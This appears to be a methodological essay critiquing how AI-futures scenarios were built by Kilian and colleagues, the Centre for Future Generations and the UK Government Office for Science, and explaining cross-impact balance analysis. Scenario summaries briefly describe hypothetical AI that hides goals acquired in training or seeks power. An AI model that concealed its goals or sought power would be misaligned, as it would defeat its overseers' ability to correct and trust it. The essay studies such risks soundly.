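Kilian and colleagues scored each pair of states by averaging the two states' likelihood ratings. Human-level AI was rated 0.51 and a competitive takeoff, in which governments and companies race for an advance they expect, was rated 0.55, so the pair received 0.53. If these ratings are probabilities, 0.53 is impossible, because the joint probability can be at most 0.51, the smaller of the two, and could be as low as 0.06. The error affects nearly every pair in the study, since the average of two unequal numbers is always greater than the smaller one.

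The ratings could be defended as scores rather than probabilities, and the numbers support this reading. Only one region can be the first to develop advanced AI, so the three regions' probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, but their likelihoods of 0.78, 0.54 and 0.27 add up to 1.59. The researchers still write many of the ratings as percentages, and one figure caption describes the leading timeline as having "almost 70 percent probability". Even read as scores, the averages show only how likely respondents found two states overall when judging each separately, not whether the two fit together.

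The study defines low capability as AI that stays roughly as capable as it was in 2022, and a fast takeoff as a leap from human-level AI to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. An analyst filling in a consistency matrix would reject this pair, but averaging gives it a likelihood of 0.36. That is higher than the 0.30 it gives to low capability with a slow transition, although those two fit together naturally.

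The researchers report that 1,120 pairs remained after they removed redundant and inconsistent ones, but 14 factors with 46 states produce only 981 pairs of states from different factors. A fifteenth factor probably explains the difference. The appendix defines three "superintelligence scenarios", such as a single intelligence emerging from the internet, and labels for three superintelligence states also appear in the study's network analysis. Counting these as a factor would add 3 × 46 = 138 pairs and bring the total to 1,119, one short of the published number. In that case, they removed only pairs that matched a state with itself or with another state of the same factor. This fits the paper's example of an inconsistent pair, "duplicative self-referenced parameters". The researchers therefore seem not to have excluded any pair because its two states conflicted.

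### Four futures sorted by severity

The researchers then used k-means clustering, which sorts points into a chosen number of groups so that each point lies near the centre of its group. Each point was a pair of states, with the pair's average impact and average likelihood as coordinates. They chose four groups and assigned each state to the group where it scored highest. The groups became these four futures.

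| Future | World | Main danger | Advanced AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Countries turn inward; AI is weak and widely available | Misuse, above all cyberattacks | After about 2062 |
| Accelerating Change | Corporate monopolies compete; AI is moderately capable | Change too fast for institutions | About 2042 to 2062 |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Many AI agents interact across networks | Distributed systems with the wrong goals | About 2042 to 2062 |
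| Emergence | Arms race; fast takeoff in a secret programme in Asia | Systems that seek power | Before 2042 |

The algorithm groups pairs whose scores are close, whether or not their states are compatible, so the futures differ mostly in severity. Respondents rated the severity of each state separately, and the mild states end up in Balancing Act and the grave ones in Emergence. The survey cannot show whether the fast takeoff, arms race and concentrated control in Emergence tend to occur together, though a reader could easily take their grouping as evidence that they do. The procedure also tends to leave out mixed futures, such as a fast takeoff under strong international governance, which are among the most useful for judging what governance could achieve.

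Some of the descriptions contain conflicts that a pairwise check might have caught. The researchers call Shadow Intelligent Networks a low-capability world, but its central state is an "AI ecology", which they define as systems that reach human and superhuman ability in several fields. In Accelerating Change, governance and safety standards improve although rival blocs compete for dominance. The researchers acknowledge that this combination is less intuitive, but present it as a benefit of the method, which produces futures that other scenario writers seldom include. Including unusual combinations could be an advantage, but a combination that emerges from similar scores has had no more scrutiny than one drawn at random.

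The researchers also calculated correlations between the factors' average ratings. The highest, 0.994, is between the dominant class of risk and the main technical safety problem. They treat figures like this as evidence of interdependence and conclude that a rapid change in one part of the system could affect others. However, the ratings are opinions. Someone pessimistic about AI will probably rate both accidents and misaligned goals as likely, and an optimist will rate both as unlikely, so the ratings would correlate even if the dangers were unrelated. The two factors also overlap by definition, since the first includes failures of AI systems as a state and names goal alignment as the key danger in that state.

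The figure of 0.994 is high enough to call for caution, because people who answer the same question twice rarely agree with themselves that closely. It probably comes from averaging, which removes the differences between individuals, or from correlating a handful of numbers, where near-perfect values often arise by chance. A high correlation produced in either way would not show that one factor influences another.

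The 79 respondents could have judged the pairs themselves. Three independent judgements on each of the 981 pairs would have required 2,943 judgements, or about 37 per person, fewer than the 46 states that each person rated for likelihood. The judgements would have been rough, and many respondents would have lacked the knowledge to judge pairs that involve both geopolitics and machine learning. But even a crude matrix would have excluded the pairing of stagnant AI with a leap to superintelligence.

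### Nine yes-or-no factors

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios. The group worked from August 2024 to April 2025, starting with 25 factors that could change important decisions and keeping the nine that seemed most independent of one another. It turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question with a fairly precise threshold.

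| Factor | "Yes" means |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI reliably carries out common office tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated AI research | AI can speed up all of AI research at least threefold, even if nobody uses it that way |
| Guardrails | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI to its developer's goals even when people can no longer check its work |
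| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all others |
| Powerful open models | The weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations are public |
| US–China escalation | Both governments run huge projects to gain a decisive advantage through AI |
| Multilateral agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, restrict the most powerful models |

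Thresholds like these improve on labels such as "strong governance" because two readers can check whether they mean the same thing. However, to keep the factors independent, the group dropped the number of people who use AI, which depends on capability, alignment and competition. None of the remaining nine factors covers how widely AI is deployed. The same configuration can therefore describe a world where self-improving AI runs the economy and one where it stays inside a laboratory, and the difference between them is central to the joint risk in the panel example.

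Nine yes-or-no factors make 2⁹ = 512 configurations and 144 cells. The group examined pairs and also triplets, which gets around the pairwise limit of an ordinary matrix. It published four exclusions:

- no automated AI research and no scalable alignment
- a clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, with no multilateral agreement
- powerful open models and inadequate guardrails
- US–China escalation without automated AI research

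If these are the only exclusions, five of the eight combinations of automated research, alignment and escalation are allowed. So are seven of the eight combinations of front-runner, narrow lead and agreement, and three of the four combinations of open models and guardrails. No rule involves useful agents, so both of its states remain. This leaves 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 configurations, or 41 percent of the original 512.

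### What the four exclusions rule out

Few of these exclusions rule out something impossible. The group says that powerful open models could exist without large-scale misuse, but that it left those worlds out because misuse matters more for policy and because it wanted fewer scenarios. That is a reasonable way to select which scenarios to write, but the selection belongs after the consistency check. Otherwise, anyone who later takes the 210 remaining scenarios as the set of possible worlds will miss the harmless ones, even though nobody judged them impossible.

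The rule also contradicts its explanation. The group meant to drop worlds with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, where guardrails work, but the published rule drops the worlds where guardrails fail. Although both versions leave 210 configurations, 70 of them differ. One of the final scenarios, Decentralised Mayhem, includes a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks that developers try to stop with closed models. This suggests that the group applied the rule as explained and that the error is in the notation.

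The exclusion about the front-runner has a similar flaw. The group explains it by describing a narrow US lead as at least a year, but its own table defines it as less than a year. A lead of at least a year would cause no conflict, since an American company could be a year ahead of everyone. Under the table's definition, the rule makes sense when the front-runner is American, because a developer a year ahead of all its rivals must be at least a year ahead of its Chinese rivals. The third factor probably matters because an agreement could create an international consortium that leads both countries.

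However, the front-runner could be Chinese. An American developer that trails a Chinese one counts as less than a year ahead of it, so this world has both a clear front-runner and a "narrow" US lead. Without a treaty, the rule eliminates it. Allowing the combination would restore 30 configurations, for a total of 240. Nothing in the explanation indicates that the group meant to rule out a Chinese lead, and the omission is serious in a study written partly for governments worried about US–China rivalry. Replacing "narrow US lead" with a factor whose states are American lead, rough parity and Chinese lead would have prevented this.

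The rule on alignment has the strangest effect, because it deletes every world in which research has not been automated and alignment remains unsolved. The group argues that AI would be less powerful without automated research, so solving alignment would be less critical. That is a reason to ignore alignment in such worlds, but the rule requires it to be solved. Read literally, the rule means that AI progress can stall only if researchers have already found a way to control systems smarter than they are. It also deletes the situation of April 2025, when the study closed, because research had not been automated and alignment had not been solved. It would be better to merge the two alignment states wherever research has not been automated, so that those configurations leave alignment unspecified.

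The group's reason for the last exclusion looks weak. It ruled out US–China escalation without automated research because it thought AI would probably not become a national security priority without exponential gains from such research. However, *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026) reports that governments across the world increasingly treat AI as a national security imperative, citing American military contracts with AI companies, export controls on chips and a Chinese drive for self-reliance. The report treats a takeoff driven by automated research only as a possible development from 2029.

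The exclusion is harder to refute, because the definition of escalation requires both governments to have launched projects worth more than 10 billion dollars, nationalised companies or formed far-reaching partnerships in pursuit of a decisive advantage. The evidence from the British officials shows growing rivalry but does not establish that both governments have done any of these things. The more serious problem is that a government that believes automated research is three years away has good reason to start its project now, so escalation could come well before the capability that the rule requires first. Without this exclusion, 252 configurations would survive.

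### From 210 configurations to five scenarios

The rules left far too many configurations to write up, so the group sorted them into about ten narratives through internal discussion. It started with situations that it thought any useful set must include, such as a contest between the US and China with automated research, a slim American lead and no treaty. It then asked whether changing another factor, such as open models, would alter the policy implications. If not, it merged the variation into an existing narrative.

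Twenty experts from civil society, academia and government commented on the drafts. The group excluded people with direct industry ties to keep the study independent of commercial interests. The authors added two endings that did not come from the 512 configurations. They had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but reviewers argued that rival blocs might settle into a long, tense coexistence, so the final Arms Race scenario includes that ending too. After the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba released strong open models, the authors added an ending to the Takeoff scenario in which many countries take part in automated research.

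The reviewers included *AI 2027*'s principal authors, Kokotajlo and Lifland, as well as staff of Convergence Analysis and RAND. Their feedback probably improved the drafts, but because many of the same people worked or advised on the published AI scenarios, agreement between those scenarios is weak evidence that they are right.

The authors decided not to assign likelihoods to the scenarios because they wanted policymakers to take each one seriously. They added yearly projections of two quantities: the computing power used in the largest training run, and AI performance on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from the evaluation organisation METR. Computing power initially grows 2.5-fold a year in the Plateau scenario and 3.5-fold in Takeoff. The projections make the scenarios easier to compare, but they cannot be used to check them, because the authors chose these rates to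 match the stories.

### The British scenarios and their second edition

Civil servants wrote the first edition of the UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) in 2023, in time for that November's AI Safety Summit, and the government published it in April 2025. They chose five factors: capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and geopolitics. They set two extreme outcomes for each factor in 2030, giving 2⁵ = 32 configurations. The team tested each outcome against those of the other factors, which takes only 40 judgements, and discarded implausible or incoherent combinations, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The project consulted more than 70 people.

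The five scenarios were Unpredictable Advanced AI, AI Disrupts the Workforce, AI "Wild West", Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, and AI Disappoints. All five leave out any new action by the British government so that officials can use them to test policies. None is mostly benign, because most of the experts thought that good outcomes would require intervention. The authors warned that they had worked quickly, that parts could soon become dated, and that the scenarios might not suit every policy question.

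The final versions score each factor from 1 to 5, while the matrix had only two extremes. Three of the five scenarios have at least one score of 3, the midpoint. For example, the Wild West scores 3 on both capability and use. These scenarios must have been moved away from the configurations that passed the consistency check. This is sensible, since few real futures would be extreme on every factor, but the check covered only combinations of extremes and provides little evidence about the points between them. The five-point scale allows 3,125 combinations, and the team had examined 32 of them.

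The second edition came out in June 2026. It separates labour displacement from adoption, because how widely people use AI and how many jobs it replaces are different questions, and so has six factors. Six factors with two extremes each would make 64 configurations. The Government Office for Science says that it used the same method as before, but the only elimination and vote it describes belong to 2023. The new set came from reviewing the old factors, rewriting the evidence and the narratives, and testing them in workshops and peer review. Its five worlds are these:

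- Slow Burn: progress slows after 2028. AI writes nearly all code but is weak at open-ended work, and organisations give it little autonomy.
- Open Frontier: progress also slows, but freely available models almost match closed ones, Chinese systems dominate outside the US and Europe, and attackers generally outpace defenders.
- Augmented Growth: AI can do most of what a remote worker does, people stay involved in most tasks, and allied countries share safety standards.
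- Transformation Economy: AI is equally capable, but two American companies control most of the market and employers replace workers on a large scale.
- Take-Off: from 2029 AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A US partnership of government and companies controls it, and the leading system hides goals that it acquired in training.

Four of the worlds have a predecessor in the first edition. The table gives the old and new scores, with an arrow where a score changed.

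| 2026 world (2023 predecessor) | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn (AI Disappoints) | 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 | 2 → 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier (Wild West) | 3 → 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth (new) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy (AI Disrupts the Workforce) | 4 → 3 | 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 4 | 1 |
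| Take-Off (Knife's Edge) | 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 5 | 2 → 1 |

Ten of the 20 comparable scores changed. An annex explains six of the changes, but it lists access in Slow Burn as 2, while the scenario itself gives 3. Some changes may reflect a new scale. The Office defines a score of 1 relative to the present, so the least capable AI of 2030 in the new edition is still well ahead of the AI of 2026. In other cases the editors changed a scenario's world to suit its theme. They lowered capability in Open Frontier from 3 to 1 so that the scenario would represent a slowdown, and raised adoption in Transformation Economy from 3 to 5 because many firms would have to use AI before it could displace as many workers as the scenario describes. The adoption change is the kind of consistency judgement a matrix should contain, but the editors made it three years after the matrix was produced.

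### The dangerous combination

Take-Off is the British scenario closest to the joint risk in the panel example, with very capable and widely adopted AI, poor security and almost no international cooperation. The expert vote behind the first edition produced no such scenario, but it did produce two dangerous ones that each lacked one part of the worst combination. Unpredictable Advanced AI had top capability and the lowest safety score, but little use of AI. Knife's Edge had top capability and use, but scored 4 out of 5 on safety.

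The editors created the combination in 2026 by merging the two scenarios, citing their overlap. By their scores, the two had little in common apart from capability and low cooperation. Access was 5 in one and 1 in the other, safety 1 and 4, and use 2 and 5. The merged scenario took its security score from the first and stayed close to the second on access and adoption. It seems a better test for policy than either original. But a group that wants a particular dangerous combination in its set would be safer looking for it directly than relying on a vote for diversity and a later merger.

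The merger also left the new edition without a world that combines top capability with little use, as Unpredictable Advanced AI did. The Office acknowledges that it generally assumes greater capability will lead to greater adoption, and that high capability could coexist with low adoption if developers restrict access or if laws and organisations hold it back. Sarma and colleagues reported a related worry, that a laboratory could make very rapid progress that outsiders cannot see. A department that plans only with the five British worlds will have no prompt to prepare for such a case, although its staff could write a variant that includes it.

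The Office also notes the heavy uncertainty in the high-capability worlds. It draws partly on METR's measurements of the longest software task AI can complete on its own about half the time. That length was about 12 hours in February 2026. The Office warns that success on structured, checkable tasks doesn't show how AI will perform in messier work or how quickly organisations will adopt it. It assigns no likelihoods to the scenarios and says that the real future could contain elements of several or move from one to another.

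Some of the Office's key findings restate its assumptions. It reports that capability will continue to increase and that adoption will keep growing in every future, and it treats such recurring themes as underlying structural features. But it had already defined the lowest capability score as AI that is substantially better than today's, and the lowest adoption score as widespread use, so none of its five scenarios could have shown anything else. The assumptions may well be right, since AI already has hundreds of millions of users, but a planner who wants to know what would happen if progress stopped altogether needs another scenario.

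### How much the matrix decided

The table follows each study from its full list of configurations to its final scenarios.

| Study | Configurations | Left after consistency judgements | How the final set came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilian and colleagues | 15,116,544 | Apparently all | Averaged ratings, clustered into four groups |
| Centre for Future Generations | 512 | 210, under the published rules | Discussion, about ten narratives, expert review, five scenarios |
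| UK, first edition | 32 | 13 | Expert vote for five, then intermediate scores |
| UK, second edition | No new list described | – | Rewriting, one merger, one new scenario |

In the second and third rows the matrix removed about 59 percent of the configurations, much less than the 90 percent that Ritchey considers typical, partly because both studies have so few factors. The later steps removed a larger share. The think tank cut 210 configurations to about ten narratives, a 21-fold reduction, compared with 2.4-fold from its rules. The British experts chose five scenarios from 13, and the matrix provided no basis for choosing among the 1,287 possible sets.

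Part of this difference is unavoidable. A consistency check only tests whether a future is possible, and AI futures usually are. Researchers still have to choose which possible futures to develop, and their reasons will include relevance, variety and severity, as they did here. In these studies, most of the futures missing from the final set failed no test, but a reader may assume that a method which starts with 512 or 15 million possibilities has searched them all and rejected the missing ones. Authors could prevent this misunderstanding by publishing one list of the configurations they ruled out as contradictory and another of those they considered possible but did not develop.

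None of the three groups had a second team repeat its exercise with the same factors, so nobody knows how much the scenarios depend on who took part. As a smaller test, two panels could separately fill in the British matrix, which has only 40 cells, within a morning and compare their shortlists. If the shortlists differed greatly, readers would know to treat the final five as one group's selection. The think tank's nine factors would need 144 verdicts from each panel, which is still manageable.

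The strongest argument for the matrix in these cases is that readers can inspect its rules. Because the Centre for Future Generations wrote down its exclusions, a critic can find the missing Chinese front-runner in a few minutes and calculate that it accounts for 30 configurations. The Centre's discussions about which narratives were essential left no comparable record, and neither did the British experts' votes. If a participant had dismissed a Chinese lead in one of those meetings, no reader could have noticed. The same is true of a scenario by a single author, who may never have considered the possibility.

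The British officials' second edition also describes in words how high and low levels of each factor relate to the other factors. Greater capability could start an arms race and fragment cooperation, or it could frighten countries into cooperating. Worldwide safety standards require cooperation, but serious security failures could bring that cooperation about. A consistency matrix would have a dash for all of these pairs, because each can occur, so it would not show the direction of the influence or the disagreement about whether it is positive or negative.

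## Adding influence between factors

Cross-impact balance analysis (CIB) scores the influence of each state on every other, which a consistency matrix leaves out. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart published the method in 2006. It belongs to an older family, cross-impact analysis, which also includes probabilistic methods. *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2023) places it between unaided thinking and mathematical simulation. It suits systems that are too complex for the first and too loosely understood for the second. AI governance fits that description, since many people hold firm views on whether accidents lead to regulation but nobody has a credible equation for it.

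### How the scoring works

The experts begin with a list of factors and states, as in morphological analysis. A typical study has 10 to 20 factors with two to four states each (Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues, 2020, *Socio-technical energy scenarios*). The experts score how each state would affect each state of every other factor, from −3 (strongly restricts) to +3 (strongly promotes). They can also take scores from published research. They score the effect of deployment on governance separately from the effect of governance on deployment, and the two scores can have opposite signs.

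The analyst then tests each configuration by adding up, for every factor, the scores that the configuration's other states give to each of that factor's possible states. Suppose the other states give strict governance a total of +3 and lax governance −3. A configuration with lax governance then fails, because its other states favour strict governance overall. A configuration passes only if every factor is in its highest-scoring state, with ties allowed. Weimer-Jehle calls such a configuration "consistent", but "stable" is clearer here because it avoids confusion with the consistency matrix. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* also describes the method as a search for "possible stable futures".

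Weimer-Jehle teaches the method with an imaginary country called Somewhereland, which has six factors, including its government, foreign policy and social cohesion. The factors' possible states combine into 486 configurations, of which only 10 pass the test. Anyone can test one configuration with pencil and paper, but a matrix of ordinary size requires so many tests that analysts use software, such as the free program ScenarioWizard. Researchers typically use the method to study energy, climate and sustainability, according to *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, the web page of ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart centre where Weimer-Jehle developed it.

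### Three factors that never settle

A small AI example needs only three factors with two states each. Progress *c* is +1 if fast and −1 if slow. Deployment *d* is +1 if broad and −1 if restricted. Governance *g* is +1 if strict and −1 if lax. Suppose a group of experts agrees on these influences:

- support for fast progress = *d* − 2*g*
- support for broad deployment = *c* − 2*g*
- support for strict governance = *c* + 2*d*

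The first line means that broad deployment promotes fast progress a little, perhaps because customers pay for research, while strict governance hinders it twice as strongly. The second means that better models attract users but strict rules hold back releases. The third means that fast progress alarms governments somewhat, and broad deployment alarms them more because it exposes more people to accidents. Each factor needs only one number, because a positive total favours the state named in the line and a negative total favours its opposite.

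In the fast, broad and lax configuration, all three totals are 1 + 2 = 3. The progress and deployment totals support fast progress and broad deployment, but the governance total favours strict rules, so the configuration fails. The table gives the totals for all eight configurations.

| Configuration | Progress | Deployment | Governance | States without enough support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, broad, strict | −1 | −1 | +3 | Fast, broad |
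| Fast, broad, lax | +3 | +3 | +3 | Lax |
| Fast, restricted, strict | −3 | −1 | −1 | Fast, strict |
| Fast, restricted, lax | +1 | +3 | −1 | Restricted |
| Slow, broad, strict | −1 | −3 | +1 | Broad |
| Slow, broad, lax | +3 | +1 | +1 | Slow, lax |
| Slow, restricted, strict | −3 | −3 | −3 | Strict |
| Slow, restricted, lax | +1 | +1 | −3 | Slow, restricted |

Every row has at least one entry in the last column, so no configuration is stable. Governance outweighs everything else in the first two rules, so strict governance requires slow progress and restricted deployment. But deployment dominates the third rule, and restricted deployment favours lax governance. Lax governance requires the opposite states of progress and deployment, which in turn favour strict governance.

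The analyst can also simulate the example by repeatedly moving every factor to its best-supported state at once and recalculating. If progress is fast, deployment broad and governance lax, governance first becomes strict. Progress then slows and developers restrict deployment. With little left to alarm them, governments relax the rules. Progress speeds up again and deployment broadens, which completes a four-step cycle. The other four configurations all enter this cycle after one step.

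Moving all factors at once is an extra assumption, since the stability test does not involve time. If the factors move one at a time, the example still never settles, but it can take a different route. Starting from fast progress, broad deployment and strict rules, developers might restrict deployment before progress slows. Governments could then relax the rules, and developers could deploy broadly again, which would prompt new rules. Deployment and governance would keep alternating while progress stayed fast. An analyst asking whether regulation slows AI would get different answers from the two versions, although both use the same scores.

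### Changing one judgement

Now suppose the experts change their minds about a single influence. They decide that broad deployment weakens regulation, because companies with many customers have more political influence and governments come to depend on their services. The third rule becomes:

- support for strict governance = *c* − 2*d*

Two configurations now pass. In the fast, broad and lax one, the totals are +3, +3 and −1, and the −1 favours lax governance. In the slow, restricted and strict one, they are −3, −3 and +1. The first set of rules describes a world that keeps overshooting as it corrects itself, while the second describes one that settles at one of two opposite extremes.

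The order of events can decide which extreme the world reaches. Suppose progress is fast, deployment is broad and governance is strict, a configuration in which none of the three states has enough support under the new rules. If developers restrict deployment first, strict governance gains support, progress slows and the world ends up slow, restricted and strict. If governments relax regulation first, the world immediately becomes fast, broad and lax, and nothing in the example reverses the change. This matters to planners because early action by regulators could have lasting effects under the new rules, whereas its effects would soon reverse under the original ones.

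The experts might disagree about both the strength and the sign of this influence. They can score the effect of broad deployment on strict governance from −3 to +3. Any negative score produces the two stable scenarios, though −1 does so through a tie, and a score of 0 or more produces no stable scenarios. The result therefore depends on whether experts think that broad deployment weakens regulation at all, and no data could currently settle that question.

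The two stable scenarios are mirror images because the example gives each state exactly the opposite influence of its alternative. Reversing every state in a stable configuration therefore always gives another stable one. Real influences may not be symmetric. A series of accidents during broad deployment could quickly lead to strict rules, while restricted deployment might do very little to remove them. CIB allows experts to score the two effects separately, and a group that uses the +1 and −1 shortcut should check that it believes the influences are symmetric.

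Analysts can also examine a policy by fixing one factor from outside, which Weimer-Jehle calls intervention analysis. Suppose that, under the original rules, a treaty keeps governance strict regardless of the other factors. Progress then settles at slow and deployment at restricted, and the cycle ends. However, the total for governance is −3, so the signatories would have to maintain the treaty against constant pressure to relax it.

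The scores also help explain why a desirable future is hard to reach. Many governments would probably like fast progress, broad deployment and strict governance together, but this combination fails under both sets of rules. In the original example, it fails only because strict governance counts −2 against progress and −2 against deployment. If better-designed regulations reduced both penalties to zero, all three states would have enough support. The group could then discuss whether such regulations exist, which is a more specific question than whether the future is plausible.

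### Incidents, pauses and restarts

The four-step cycle resembles what could happen at an AI company. A serious incident alarms managers and officials, the company pauses training or holds back a model, and work resumes once the alarm fades or the safeguards improve. In the example's terms, fast progress and broad deployment create pressure for strict control. Strict control then slows both, which removes the pressure.

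Even a clear case of this sequence would only illustrate the feedback. The company might have repaired the fault permanently and restarted in a new stable configuration with stricter controls than before. It might also have resumed because investors lost patience, while officials remained just as worried. To tell these cases apart, an analyst would need to know whether controls returned to their earlier level after the restart and whether later incidents led to further pauses.

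The example is also too coarse for this purpose. A study of pauses would need at least two governance factors, one for companies and one for governments, because a company's own pause and a government's regulation are different and one may reduce the demand for the other. It would also need evidence about how long events last, because the example gives only their order, and a two-week pause has very different consequences from a two-year one.

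### The climate scenarios re-examined

Climate research provides a test on scenarios that governments and scientists had used for years. The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* in 2000. Six modelling teams produced 40 scenarios from four storylines, short descriptions of how the world might develop. The A1 storyline has very rapid economic growth, a population that peaks mid-century and fast adoption of new technology, while A2 describes a very varied world. The panel called all 40 scenarios equally valid. It relied on the storylines to keep the assumptions behind the numbers consistent, but the people who wrote them had not used a formal check.

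Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, applied CIB to this set. They scored the existing scenarios for internal consistency, then built and ranked a very large number of other combinations of the same elements. They found that the four main storylines varied widely in internal consistency and that the IPCC's set contained too few scenarios with highly carbon-intensive development.

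This second finding matters more for risk. A world that burns a lot of carbon is among the outcomes climate planners most need to consider, and the expert storylines covered it less than the influences between the factors would justify. The expert vote behind the first British AI scenarios left a similar gap. A systematic search can find such gaps because it examines every combination, including those no participant would have thought of.

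The study shows that a set of scenarios written by capable people and used for a decade could differ substantially from what a systematic analysis of the same factors implies. The two findings don't show what will happen to emissions. A high rank means that a combination agrees with the experts' scores, not that it is probable, and the experts could be wrong about the influences.

Weimer-Jehle and colleagues cite Schweizer and Kriegler's study and two others as cases where CIB found futures that group discussion had missed. They also report a case from steel industry research where combining the factors freely would have produced misleading conclusions, and CIB helped by narrowing the range of futures. Their review may be biased in the method's favor, since it collects opinions from people who used or studied CIB, and its lead author invented the method.

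### Cross-impact analysis for AI companies

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed ten techniques that risk managers use in other industries, including aviation and nuclear power. They graded each technique for use by AI developers as strongly recommended, recommended or encouraged. Cross-impact analysis received the lowest grade, encouraged, as did checklists and a method for finding unsafe states in complex systems.

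In the version they describe, experts estimate the probability of each event, both on its own and given each of the other events. A computer then checks the estimates against each other and generates likely scenarios. They suggest that a company use this method to plan a year or more ahead. The events might include new models from competitors, funding rounds and the founding of new companies. The company could then estimate how releasing its own model would change the probabilities of the other events.

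Such effects already matter to release decisions. Koessler and Schuett report that OpenAI consulted professional forecasters before it launched GPT-4, and that the forecasters predicted a delay would reduce competitive dynamics. This prediction covers only the influence of the launch date on rivals' behaviour. Cross-impact analysis would add influences in the other direction, such as whether slower rivals would make OpenAI more willing to delay its next model, as well as the effects on investors and new entrants.

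They found theoretical arguments that the technique improves forecasts, mainly by forcing experts to make their estimates consistent with one another, but no empirical studies of its accuracy. Collecting and analysing the opinions can take several months, which is a long time for a company deciding on a release. They also warn that the usual simulations concentrate on the most likely scenarios and may neglect extreme outcomes, including catastrophes. They recommend starting with the company's own experts and existing software, and bringing in outsiders if the first attempt proves useful.

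They prefer probabilities to scores, but they point to free software that the Stuttgart centre wrote for a method based on scores. Anyone following both suggestions would need to convert between probabilities and scores or find a different program. Their warning about likely scenarios also applies less directly to CIB, which can examine every configuration and does not rank them by probability.

The AI application they cite, the study by Kilian and colleagues, is a weak precedent for cross-impact analysis in the sense described here, because no respondent judged how one state affects another. The later scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations and the British government also lack influence scores, although the second British edition describes some influences in words.

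Turning those descriptions into scores would not take long. Six factors give 6 × 5 = 30 directed influences to consider. If each factor has two extremes, the group needs 120 scores, or 30 if it accepts the symmetry described above. Where a description allows opposing effects, the officials could run the test once for each reading and see which of their five worlds pass both times.

### Whose judgement the scores contain

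A CIB result can look more objective than its inputs. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues list this among the method's challenges and quote other researchers on its "air of rigour". One of them, Kemp-Benedict, warns that the worldviews of the people who fill in the table affect the result, and that the formal procedure can hide this. In the AI example, the output looks like a finding about AI governance, but whether there are two stable futures or none depends on a single opinion about the political influence of companies.

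Asking more experts does not remove the difficulty, because the result also depends on how the analyst combines their answers. Suppose one expert rates the effect of broad deployment on strict governance as +2 and another rates it as −2. The average, 0, produces no stable scenario, which is also the first expert's result, so the second expert's two scenarios disappear from the report. A consensus reached in discussion may be no better, since Weimer-Jehle and colleagues note that it can reflect a majority vote or the relative power of the group's members.

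It is safer to analyse each expert's matrix separately and then compare the scenarios. A scenario that most of the matrices produce does not depend on one disputed score. If the scenarios differ, the group can look for the scores responsible. In the example, the two experts would soon find the cell on which they disagree and could discuss the relevant evidence. This is an advantage over storylines written in a workshop, where the same disagreement may never come up. The comparison requires the experts to write down a reason for each score, as Ritchey recommends for consistency matrices.

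### Influences that depend on a third factor

The test gives each pair of states a single influence score and adds up the scores, so it cannot represent an influence that changes with a third factor. For example, broad deployment might strengthen regulation when progress is fast, because each new model brings new accidents, but weaken it when progress is slow, because people get used to the technology and companies gain political influence.

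Weimer-Jehle's book handles such cases with a separate matrix for each state of the third factor. In the example, the analyst would use the rule *c* + 2*d* for configurations with fast progress and *c* − 2*d* for those with slow progress. This gives one stable scenario, with slow progress, restricted deployment and strict governance. The fast, broad and lax scenario fails because fast progress now makes broad deployment a reason for stricter rules. The same three factors have produced no stable scenarios, two, or one, depending on how the experts describe a single relationship.

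Separate matrices are practical when only a few influences depend on context. If most of them do, the number of matrices grows rapidly and the work becomes similar to judging whole configurations. AI may be closer to this situation than energy systems are, because a large change in capability could alter how companies, governments and markets react to everything else. Weimer-Jehle lists an assumption of stable trends among the limitations of CIB, and that assumption would be hard to defend for transformative AI.

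### The number of judgements

A CIB matrix has twice as many cells as a consistency matrix, because each pair of states needs a score in both directions. Ten factors with three states each require 810 scores instead of 405. Twenty factors with four states each, at the upper end of the usual range, require 6,080. Many factors have no direct influence on each other, and the experts can leave those blocks of the matrix empty. Even so, Weimer-Jehle and colleagues report that the time it takes is one of the method's main drawbacks.

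The work involved pushes groups to use fewer factors, which can affect the result because dropping a factor also removes every influence that passes through it. For example, accidents might be the main route by which broad deployment leads to stricter rules. A group that drops accidents has to include their effect in the score from deployment to governance, or the analysis loses that feedback. Koessler and Schuett's estimate of several months suggests that a company would need to build its matrix before it faces a decision, then update the scores that have changed.

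A large matrix can also leave too many stable scenarios to write up. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues describe a study of the German energy transition that produced 1,725 scenarios for statistical analysis and developed four in detail. Choosing those four raises the same questions as choosing among the combinations that pass a consistency matrix.

### Unstable futures can still do harm

The most serious objection for AI risk is that the method excludes unstable configurations even if they are dangerous. Under the original rules, the fast, broad and lax configuration is unstable, so the method would leave it out of the final set, but the cycle passes through it once every four steps. If catastrophic accidents are most likely in that configuration, the danger returns each time, and a single pass may be enough to cause one. A state counts as unstable if the other factors push away from it, regardless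 of how much damage could occur before it changes.

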